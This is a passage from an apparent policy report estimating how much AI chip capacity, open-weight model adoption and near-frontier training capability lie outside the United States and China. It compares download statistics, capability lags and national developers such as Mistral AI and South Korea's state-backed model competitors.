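Customs records can also be wrong before a chip leaves the first country. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipper had declared them as electric components. If the shipment had gone through, a count of servers by trade code would have missed it, and the servers would have stayed in Malaysia's total. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, which creates a record of legal exports but also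 gives smugglers another reason to mislabel their shipments.

Smuggling may explain most of the difference between China's 10% share by location and its share of just over 5% by ownership. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives 1.9 million, or about 9% of the world total. If the location data already include the smuggled chips through Chinese import records, the 18% share located outside the United States and China needs little correction. If the data include none of them, that share is about three percentage points too high, or eight points at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

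A few chips may be moving the other way. WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses, identified several Chinese firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it got them from Malaysia. Such chips would again count toward the share outside the United States and China, but in a country where neither government could easily inspect them. A catalog offer doesn't prove a sale, though, and WireScreen's evidence doesn't show how many chips, if any, have reached Russia.

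## Releases and downloads of open-weight models

Few of the open-weight models that people use come from outside the United States and China, and the share that do has fallen since 2023. European models had more than half of all downloads of the leading open language models at the end of 2023, but only about 6% of new downloads in the year to March 2026. Chinese companies now make the most capable open-weight models, the best of which was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026.

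### How many models each country releases

The number of models a country releases is weak evidence of what its developers can build, because anyone can upload a model, including a slightly altered copy of someone else's. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site had more than two million public models in 2025 and that about half of them had fewer than 200 downloads.

Downloads are concentrated in a tiny fraction of these models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week accounted for 49.6% of downloads over five years. Hugging Face attributes the same percentage to the top 200 models, but the paper's figure covers all 2,875.

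A list of the main developers is more useful than a count of uploads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assigns 24 developers to regions. Nine are American, 13 are Chinese and two (8%) are European: Mistral AI and Hugging Face itself, which makes the small SmolLM models. Two of these labels are doubtful, since Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and AI21 Labs, which is on the American list, is Israeli. Correcting both still leaves two of the 24, Mistral AI and AI21 Labs, outside the United States and China.

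The list has no region for South Korea, Canada, Japan or the Gulf states, although developers in all of them publish weights. Three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending page at the same time in February 2026, and Hugging Face names France and South Korea as competitive in popular new models from startups. But trending reflects short-term interest, and Hugging Face says engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average.

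### Downloads of every kind of model

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models and 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total. The logs count at most one download per user per model per day. The study covers every type of model on the site, including image generators, speech recognizers and the small text classifiers that run inside search tools.

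Most of the paper's results exclude downloads of models more than a year old. Without this rule, old models would rank far too high because software keeps downloading them automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its routine tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

The researchers assigned each model to the country where its publisher has its headquarters. To protect privacy, they assigned no country to individual users. They also assigned none to groups that exist mainly online or in several countries. Models from these two categories make up more than half of recent downloads, so the share from outside the United States and China depends heavily on how one counts them.

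The first two columns of figures in the table give the shares from the paper. The last column gives the better-known figures from the study's public dashboard, including 44.2% for China. "Other countries" includes whatever the published top-ten lists leave out.

| | Paper: all models, 2020–2025 | Paper: models created Aug 2024–Aug 2025 | Dashboard: downloads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% | 27.9% |
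| China | 6.3% | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% | 13.9% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% | 7.2% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% | In other countries |
| Other countries | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| **Outside share of all downloads** | **16%** | **10%** | **7%** |
| **Outside share without unassigned publishers** | **32%** | **22%** | **9%** |
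| **Outside share if all unassigned publishers are outside** | **66%** | **67%** | **28%** |

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributed the dashboard figures to the paper, but they don't match the paper's table. The dashboard figures count downloads made in 2025 of models less than a year old. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) describe counting downloads the same way, cite the dashboard as their source and put China's share at over 45%.

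The dashboard relies on public download counts, which are less precise than the internal logs. Its results differ greatly from those of Longpre and colleagues, although they describe the difference as slight. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025 alone, more than the 2.2 billion that their paper counts for all countries over five years. Much of the excess is probably repeated downloading by the same users and programs.

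The paper's data are therefore better, but more than half of its recent downloads are not assigned to a country, and it would be wrong to count them all as coming from third countries. Three online groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They mostly convert other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to run on ordinary computers. The 67% in the table is an upper limit, not an estimate. If most of the unassigned downloads are of repackaged American and Chinese models, the true outside share is closer to 10% than to 22%.

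*Economies of Open Intelligence* also tries crediting each download to the original model that the downloaded one came from. The procedure, explained in a revised version of the paper, is to follow the listed parent models back until one has no known parent, then credit that model's developer and country. By this rule Germany becomes one of the more prominent countries, probably because so many models derive from image generators with German origins.

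Image generators also seem to account for much of the other countries' share. The United Kingdom's 3.6% of recent downloads equals the share of one publisher, the account for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and India's 3.4% equals that of an account called strangerzonehf. If these matches are not coincidental, two publishers account for about seven of third countries' ten percentage points. Among the most popular models, text generators received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Most of this outside share therefore has little to do with the general-purpose systems that a US–China agreement would limit.

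### Europe's share of language model downloads

*The ATOM Report* is closer to what a negotiator needs because it covers only models that produce text. It uses monthly figures from Hugging Face for six large developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and daily running totals for every public model since then. It reports only three regions, so Europe's share is the only available measure of the share outside the United States and China.

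| Date | European downloads | All three regions | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Not given | Not given | Over 50% |
| March 2025 (running total) | 65 million | 339 million | 19% |
| March 2026 (running total) | 163 million | 2.04 billion | 8% |
| Added from March 2025 to March 2026 | 98 million | 1.70 billion | 6% |

Europe's early lead came entirely from two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Chinese models passed them in the summer of 2025. Lambert and Brand give no figure for Europe at the end of 2024, but its share must have fallen from over 50% to 19% in the roughly 14 months before March 2025.

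European downloads still grew 2.5-fold in the last year of the series. The share fell because American downloads grew fourfold and Chinese downloads twelvefold.

If Hugging Face's SmolLM models count as American, the 8% drops to between 6% and 7%. Mistral AI alone had 124 million downloads in January 2026, and by then DeepSeek had overtaken it. In Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that OpenAI's two open models were getting about as many downloads a month at the end of 2025 as all of Mistral's models combined.

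The revised report also lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026. Eight of the 70 models are European, seven of them from Mistral AI. These eight account for 145 million of the 2.35 billion downloads, or 6%. This gives no sign that the European share has recovered since March, when it was 8%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one leaves out less popular models and doesn't filter out unusual spikes.

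All eight of those European models date from 2024 or earlier. Mistral AI does best among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, where it has four of the top ten and 27% of their downloads. None of the top ten models above 250 billion parameters comes from outside the United States and China. Mistral Large 4 is that large, but it came out after the list.

Hugging Face's own figures give a higher upper limit for the outside share. For February 2025 to February 2026, daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports 41% of downloads for China and 36.5% for the United States, which leaves at most 22.5% for all other countries. The paper's recent table gives nearly the same split (40%, 37% and 22%) after unassigned publishers are removed, so Hugging Face may have removed them too. If it didn't, the 22.5% includes those publishers and the outside share is lower, possibly by a lot.

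The regional totals in *The ATOM Report* add up to 2.04 billion downloads, but the report also gives a total of over 3 billion for all tracked models and doesn't fully explain the difference. Filtering probably accounts for part of it, since suspicious spikes were removed from the data up to July 2025. Some of it could come from models that belong to none of the three regions, in which case Europe's share understates the share of all models from outside the United States and China. *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, a post in the same team's newsletter, announced a dashboard with daily figures by geography, which should make this easier to check.

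### What a download counts

Lambert and Brand count every web request for a model's files as a download. If a company's testing system fetches a model 1,000 times a day, it adds 1,000 downloads to Lambert and Brand's total and one to Longpre and colleagues' total. A company that serves all its customers from one downloaded copy adds one to both. Cloud providers also keep copies of popular models, and Hugging Face's logs don't record customers' use of those copies.

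Automated requests tend to be for small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads counted in *The ATOM Report*. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. These figures are strong evidence that Qwen is popular with programmers, but they don't show that Alibaba's customers do more with AI than OpenAI's do.

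Lambert and Brand correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

relative adoption = a model's downloads after *t* days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after *t* days

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The tenth-ranked model in its size class had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scores 4.8, the ratio of the two. Some large American models do much better by this measure than by total downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, still scored 20 six months after release.

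The published outside shares are probably too high because they omit Chinese platforms. Neither study includes Alibaba's ModelScope, which hosts many of the same models as Hugging Face, mainly for users in China. If including ModelScope added 500 million downloads of Chinese models to the March 2026 total, Europe's 163 million downloads would be 6.4% of the total instead of 8%.

The national figures also don't show where the people downloading a model live. Hugging Face doesn't offer downloads by region, according to the author's reply to a reader on Interconnects. But Hugging Face has published one comparison, which found that models are typically used most in the region that made them. European models may therefore be used more in Europe than their worldwide share suggests.

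These differences explain most of the disagreement between the studies. China has 17% of recent downloads in the paper and 56% of the running total in *The ATOM Report*. Excluding the unassigned publishers raises the paper's figure to 40%. The rest of the gap probably comes from repeated downloads, which the paper removes, and from image and speech models, which *The ATOM Report* leaves out. The studies also cover different periods, and Chinese downloads grew quickly after the paper's data ended in August 2025.

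Third countries' share has fallen in both studies. In the paper, their share excluding unassigned publishers is 32% over the whole period and 22% for recent models. The decline is more certain than any single percentage, and Longpre and colleagues warn against treating national download shares as a measure of geopolitical strength.

### Derived models and hosted use

Derived models are evidence that someone did more with a model than download it. Lambert and Brand count new models on Hugging Face that name a model they track as a parent and have more than five downloads. They leave out copies that were only converted to another file format.

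The share of new derived models built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while the share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's decline is steeper here than in downloads because these shares are for single months, while the download figures are cumulative and still include Mistral's early success.

These percentages refer to the country of the parent model, so if a Korean company adapts a Qwen model, the result counts toward China's 70%. The 4% therefore measures how much developers elsewhere build on European models, not how many derived models come from Europe.

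OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, provides evidence of how much models are used because it counts tokens rather than downloads. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Models from all other countries combined, including the United States, therefore had at most 27.3%.

OpenRouter has its own biases. Lambert and Brand received data on only the ten most used open models each month, so a Mistral model in 11th place would count as zero. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users are a limited group and it overrepresents models that are hard to get elsewhere. Shares can also change abruptly. The Chinese company Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% of tokens within about a month of releasing one model.

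Open models are also only part of the market. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue, which found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If 6% of the remaining 20% went to third countries' open models, they would have just over 1% of all usage. This calculation is only illustrative, because downloads are not the same as usage.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

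Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap in the Epoch Capabilities Index was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI calculates the four-month lag by averaging daily gaps, as in its comparison of China and the United States, but it uses a generous rule for when an open model has caught up with a closed one. The open model only has to score higher in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index. If its central score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

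Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

Later figures are lower, but they come from different methods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found a gap of 3.4 months in June 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4. The widest gap in its series was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days (about three months) behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days (just under six months) behind.

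Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave the new model 55 points on 23 October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot at first offered it only as a hosted service and promised the weights by 4 November. Its lag is up to 12 days longer if measured from the release of the weights.

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for public tests. The figures also leave out closed models that laboratories have not released.

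The most capable open-weight model was Chinese throughout Epoch AI's 2026 analysis. DeepSeek-V3.2 led at the start of January with 146.5 points, and Kimi K2.6 led from 20 April. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. Lambert and Brand also found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024, on Artificial Analysis's index and in user votes on the Arena leaderboard.

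Developers outside the United States and China released models competitive with the best open-weight models until at least the spring of 2024. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, scored 118.0 points, compared with 113.1 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 117.4 for Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, scored 121.2. By 2025, Mistral AI's open-weight models were roughly nine months or more behind the overall frontier.

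Developers in third countries can use much better models than they make. The best model from outside the United States and China in the September capability scores was 16 months behind the frontier when it came out, but a company in Paris or Seoul with enough chips can download one that is about three months behind. Agreed limits on American and Chinese developers could slow the release of better open models but would not remove the copies that people elsewhere already have.

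## Records of the leading developers outside the two countries

Two companies outside the United States and China, Mistral AI in France and Motif Technologies in South Korea, have probably shown that they can train a near-frontier model without starting from American or Chinese weights. About four others could plausibly do so with more chips. No developer outside the two countries has trained such a model without American chips.

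### The developers side by side

The table lists a leading general-purpose language model for each developer. Where a developer has published only a model's size and amount of training data, the compute figure is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers with a 2025 entry may have released a better model since. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

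| Developer | Model and date | Parameters (active) | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Origin | Chips and cloud | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Large 4, Oct 2026 | 1T (49B) | 1.5–2.6 × 10²⁵ | Open, custom license | From scratch | Nvidia, own data centers | Private, €3 billion in Sept 2026 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Command A+, 2026 | 218B (25B) | Unknown | Open | Own line of models | StackIT cloud planned | Private, about $20 billion valuation with Aleph Alpha |
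| Motif (South Korea) | Motif 3, Jul 2026 | 314B (13B) | Unknown | Open, noncommercial | Own model | Nvidia, state-supplied | Private and state |
| Upstage (South Korea) | Solar Open 2, Jul 2026 | 250B (15B) | 1–8 × 10²⁴ | Open, own license | From scratch | Nvidia, state-supplied | Private and state |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | A.X K2, Jul 2026 | 688B (33B) | Unknown | Open | Own model | Nvidia, state-supplied | Parent company and state |
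| LG AI Research (South Korea) | K-EXAONE 2.0, Jul 2026 | 750B (37B) | Unknown | Open | Enlarged from an existing model | Nvidia, state-supplied | Parent company and state |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, 2025 | 32B | Unknown | Open | Own language model, Chinese encoders | Nvidia partner, own cloud | Listed company |
| TII (UAE) | Falcon-H1 34B, May 2025 | 34B | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Open | From scratch | Nvidia | State |
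| MBZUAI (UAE) | K2-V2, Dec 2025 | 70B | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Open | From scratch | Unknown | State |
| G42 (UAE) | Jais 2, Dec 2025 | 70B | Unknown | Open | From scratch | Cerebras (American) | State-linked, Microsoft |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Sarvam 105B, Feb 2026 | 105B (10B) | 7 × 10²³ | Open | From scratch | Nvidia, state-subsidized | Private and state |
| NTT (Japan) | tsuzumi 2, Oct 2025 | 30B | Unknown | Closed | From scratch | Unknown | Listed company |
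| Rakuten (Japan) | Rakuten AI 3.0, Mar 2026 | About 700B (40B) | Mostly DeepSeek's | Open | Derived from DeepSeek-V3 | Unknown | Listed company and state |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jamba Large 1.7, Jul 2025 | 398B (94B) | Unknown | Open | From scratch | Nvidia | Private, including Google and Nvidia |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 70B, Sept 2025 | 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Open | From scratch | Nvidia, public supercomputer | State |

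TII is the Technology Innovation Institute, and MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in Abu Dhabi. The sizes and licenses of the four South Korean models from July come from Seo (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*. The size of Command A+ comes from Upstage's model card *Solar Open2 250B*, which compares Command A+ with Upstage's own model.

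Almost all of these developers publish their models' weights. Mistral Large 4 is the only model in the table with a compute estimate above 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the other estimates are well below that.

Several developers began by adapting another developer's weights and later trained their own. Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B, released in December 2023, from Mistral 7B, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry. Sarvam AI adapted a Mistral model in May 2025 and released its own nine months later. MBZUAI built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and three months later released K2-V2, which it trained itself. A developer whose current model is labelled "derived" may therefore be closer to training its own than the label suggests.

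### Mistral AI's evidence is strongest in programming

CEPA rated Mistral AI "mid-tier at best" in the second half of 2026, but that was before Mistral launched Large 4. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to its launch page, fewer than the 4,000 in press reports.

Mistral's Large 4 scores 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, about the same as GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, and uses 47% fewer tokens per task. Mistral published that result with the weights in late October. It also reported 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept the model's changes, compared with 19.3% for the best Chinese open model it listed. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open models, but they preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts.

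Mistral chose which of these results to publish, and small differences between coding scores mean little. Franzen pointed out that the ranking on one coding test, DeepSWE, changes with the software that connects a model to its tools. Mistral's own scores are also unstable. It reported a score of 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index for the October preview, using results from before the public launch of the test software. The final version scored 48%, although three more weeks of training had raised its score on one of the index's three tests from 28% to 41%.

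Cybersecurity is harder to judge because some models refuse the tasks. On one test, a model has to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. The preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, but Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more capable than they are at hacking. On the full Cyber Index it scored 51%, behind two Chinese open models at 56% and 57%. Still, an agreement meant to limit cyberattacks has to consider whether models refuse such tasks as well as how capable they are, and anyone can download Large 4.

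Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. If an agreement made American models harder to get, demand for Mistral's models would probably grow.

### South Korea's largest model is not its best

The South Korean government runs a competition to develop national AI models and supplies the competitors with chips. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the four models in the second round ranked almost in reverse order of size:

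| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314B | 13B | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250B | 15B | 37 |
| A.X K2 | 688B | 33B | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750B | 37B | 31 |

In August, before Large 4, the science ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif 3 scored about 11 points below Claude Opus 5.5's October score, if the index didn't change in between.

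The government dropped Motif from the competition anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25, and the ministry said Motif did worse on usability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. One of its complaints was that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four, but this is just because a 100-point index was rescaled to the 25 points it carried in the evaluation (16 × 0.25 = 4). Its broader complaint is stronger if the aim is to build the most capable model, because the next batch of state chips went to three teams with lower scores.

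The ministry promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for the second half of 2026, up from about 768. This is probably the number for each team rather than the total for all three, because ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the number of servers used to develop Upstage's Solar models had doubled from 60 to 120, which makes 960 chips at the usual eight per server. If so, each team would have about a quarter as many chips as Mistral used.

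Upstage is the only one of the four with published training figures, and they imply different amounts of compute. Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage also reports 2 million chip-hours on B200s, each rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30–50% utilization, that would be 5 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both figures described the same stage of training, utilization would be only about 7%. The chip-hours probably include later training and time lost to restarts. Even the high estimate is less than Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

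### How to tell a from-scratch model from a derived one

Unlike a derived model, a from-scratch model starts with random weights. Outsiders have four main kinds of evidence for telling the two apart.

**Architecture**, the arrangement and sizes of a model's layers, is weak evidence of whether one model was built from another. Anyone can copy a published design and train it from random weights, so two models with the same architecture may share no training. A developer can also change the architecture and keep the weights. Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B by duplicating layers of Mistral 7B, which increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, and then training the result further.

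**The tokenizer** divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model has a set of weights for each entry. Developers who adapt a model usually keep its tokenizer, because a new vocabulary would make many of those weights useless. If two models share a distinctive vocabulary, that is a reason to check whether one was adapted from the other, but it isn't proof, since some developers use a public tokenizer with a new model. A different vocabulary doesn't rule out adaptation either, because some developers replace the tokenizer of an existing model.

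**Weight similarity** can be the strongest evidence. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1. Most of a model's weights are spread around zero, so in unrelated models the positive and negative products nearly cancel and the score is close to zero. A score of 0.99 across millions of such weights is almost certainly not a coincidence.

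The measure fails for weights that are nearly all positive, because then the products can't cancel. If two unrelated lists both have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, their expected similarity is roughly:

m² / (m² + s²)

With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives 0.99 for unrelated models. One remedy is to subtract each list's average first, and another is to check how similar other pairs of unrelated models are.

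When other evidence is ambiguous, a developer can show that it trained a model from scratch by publishing logs that begin with random weights, copies of the model saved during training, and enough of the data and code for others to repeat part of the run. A consistent set of these would be difficult to fake.

None of this shows whether a developer trained its model on text written by American or Chinese models. A model trained on such text can have entirely original weights and still depend on foreign developers. Upstage, for instance, used synthetic data to make up for a shortage of Korean text, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*.

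### The dispute over South Korea's state-backed models

The first round of the South Korean competition led to two accusations of copying based on high cosine similarities, one weak and the other correct.

The first concerned Upstage's Solar Open 100B, the predecessor of Solar Open 2. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage might have adapted it from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. According to KoreaTechDesk, he reported a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals that pass between layers. Upstage maintained that it had built Solar Open 100B from scratch, and its chief executive held a verification meeting to answer the charge.

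Sionic AI later undercut its own argument in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis gives the original similarity as 0.99 and explains that LayerNorm weights stay mostly positive in many language models, so their shared average inflates the score. By the formula above, unrelated weights reach a similarity of 96.8% if their average is 5.5 times their standard deviation. The original comparison was therefore poor evidence of copying. That didn't prove Upstage was innocent, but Upstage had other evidence and the ministry let it advance.

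The second accusation concerned Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think. The model processes images with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns them into numbers the language model can use. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that developers found a 99.51% similarity between this encoder's weights and those of Alibaba's Qwen encoder. Naver admitted using the Qwen encoder, so the accusation does not depend on that figure.

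The dispute was about whether it mattered that Naver had used the encoder's weights unchanged. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data, The Asia Business Daily reported. Critics accepted that an encoder could be compared to borrowed eyes or ears, but argued that taking trained weights also meant borrowing another model's intelligence, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*.

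Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis defended it, pointing out that the vision and audio encoders Naver had taken from Qwen are separate neural networks. Naver's scores were high enough to advance, but the ministry eliminated it on 15 January 2026 for failing the independence test, a judgment the ministry said included technical, policy and ethical considerations, as VentureSquare reported. The ministry eliminated NC AI the same day for low scores. Naver said it respected the decision and wasn't considering a second attempt, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

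The ministry applied its rule reasonably, but a count of independent capability does not need such a strict rule. If Alibaba's encoder became unavailable, Naver would have to install and train another, but it would still have its language model, which provides most of the capabilities relevant to an agreement on advanced AI. Naver therefore belongs with the developers that can train a language model without foreign weights, though it has not yet shown that it can train a near-frontier one.

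LG's latest model raises a different problem with the phrase "from scratch". Jeong (2026), in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*, reported that LG used "upcycling", which reuses the trained weights of an existing model inside a larger one, to reach 750 billion parameters quickly. The weights probably came from LG's own earlier model, in which case the new model doesn't depend on another developer even though its training didn't start from random numbers. Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported that the outside experts in the second round also checked whether models met a minimum standard of independence. LG advanced.

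Similar disputes have come up elsewhere. In March 2026, users found that the configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0 identified it as a DeepSeek-V3 model. In September, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing was accused of repackaging China's GLM-5.2 as its flagship, Quasar 1.1 438B (Luo, 2026, *号称“欧洲顶尖”的AI模型，被曝基于智谱GLM5.2“套壳*). If models were counted by developer, Rakuten's 700 billion parameters would make Japan look like a rival to France, although DeepSeek did nearly all of the training.

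### Training over the internet

Some groups train models on chips in several countries, linked by ordinary internet connections. The main difficulty is communication between the chips, which in a normal training run share their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one full set of corrections is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

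Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the other sites a heavily compressed summary of what changed. The sites combine these summaries and continue training. This method needs far less bandwidth, but it is somewhat less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

The largest completed run reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the American company Prime Intellect finished in November 2024. The estimate for Mistral Large 4 is 30 to 55 times as high as Covenant-72B's total. For INTELLECT-3, a larger model from November 2025, Prime Intellect instead started from Chinese weights and trained in a single cluster.

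Covenant-72B is hard to assign to one country because anyone with suitable hardware could join its training run without approval. Counting by either location or use would divide it among the participants' countries. The run was so small that this hardly affects the outside share for now. It also didn't reduce dependence on American hardware, since participants used Nvidia's data-center chips.

### Companies of unclear nationality

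Cohere signed an agreement on 16 September 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany, and the combined company plans to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, according to Cohere. Regulators still have to approve the deal, which Deutscher (2026) covered in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is to invest €500 million and supply computing power through its StackIT cloud.

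Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha doesn't change the share of near-frontier capability outside the United States and China, since Cohere is Canadian and Aleph Alpha is German. It also removes little independent capability, because Aleph Alpha had already moved from developing frontier models to making software for integrating AI, as CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) noted.

Foreign investment complicates other cases. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September, and the American investors included Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. At a valuation of more than €21 billion, the new shares total about 14% of the company, so the round didn't put Mistral under American ownership. Nvidia has more influence over Mistral as its chip supplier than as one of many shareholders. The same is true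 of Naver, which called Nvidia's investment in it strategic.

G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, is more exposed to American pressure. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board, and G42 trained its Jais models on machines from Cerebras, another American company.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company is clearly subject to American law, but an agreement that covered only work done in the United States might not apply to its research in Israel.

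Companies can also move between countries. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, Beijing opened a review of the deal. A count by headquarters would no longer have listed Manus as Chinese, although the Chinese government still claimed some authority over it. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so which country it is counted under has little effect on the share of near-frontier training. A move by a developer like DeepSeek would change the totals far more.

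### How many could do it alone

The number of near-frontier developers outside the two countries depends on how "near-frontier" is defined and how much credit developers get for work they haven't yet done. Mistral AI has the best claim to be one. It trained Large 4 from scratch in its own data centers, and the model matches leading Chinese open models in programming, though less clearly in other fields. Motif has the next best claim, based on a single index score. Neither company's model is in the September capability data, so it is uncertain whether either meets the 12-month cutoff.

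Cohere, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are the next group. As far as anyone has shown, they have trained large models without relying on foreign weights, but none has matched Motif's score. SemiAnalysis concluded from the South Korean results that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think. If so, the number of capable developers could rise quickly. A reasonable count is therefore two developers now, and about six if the others get more computing power and improve their methods somewhat.

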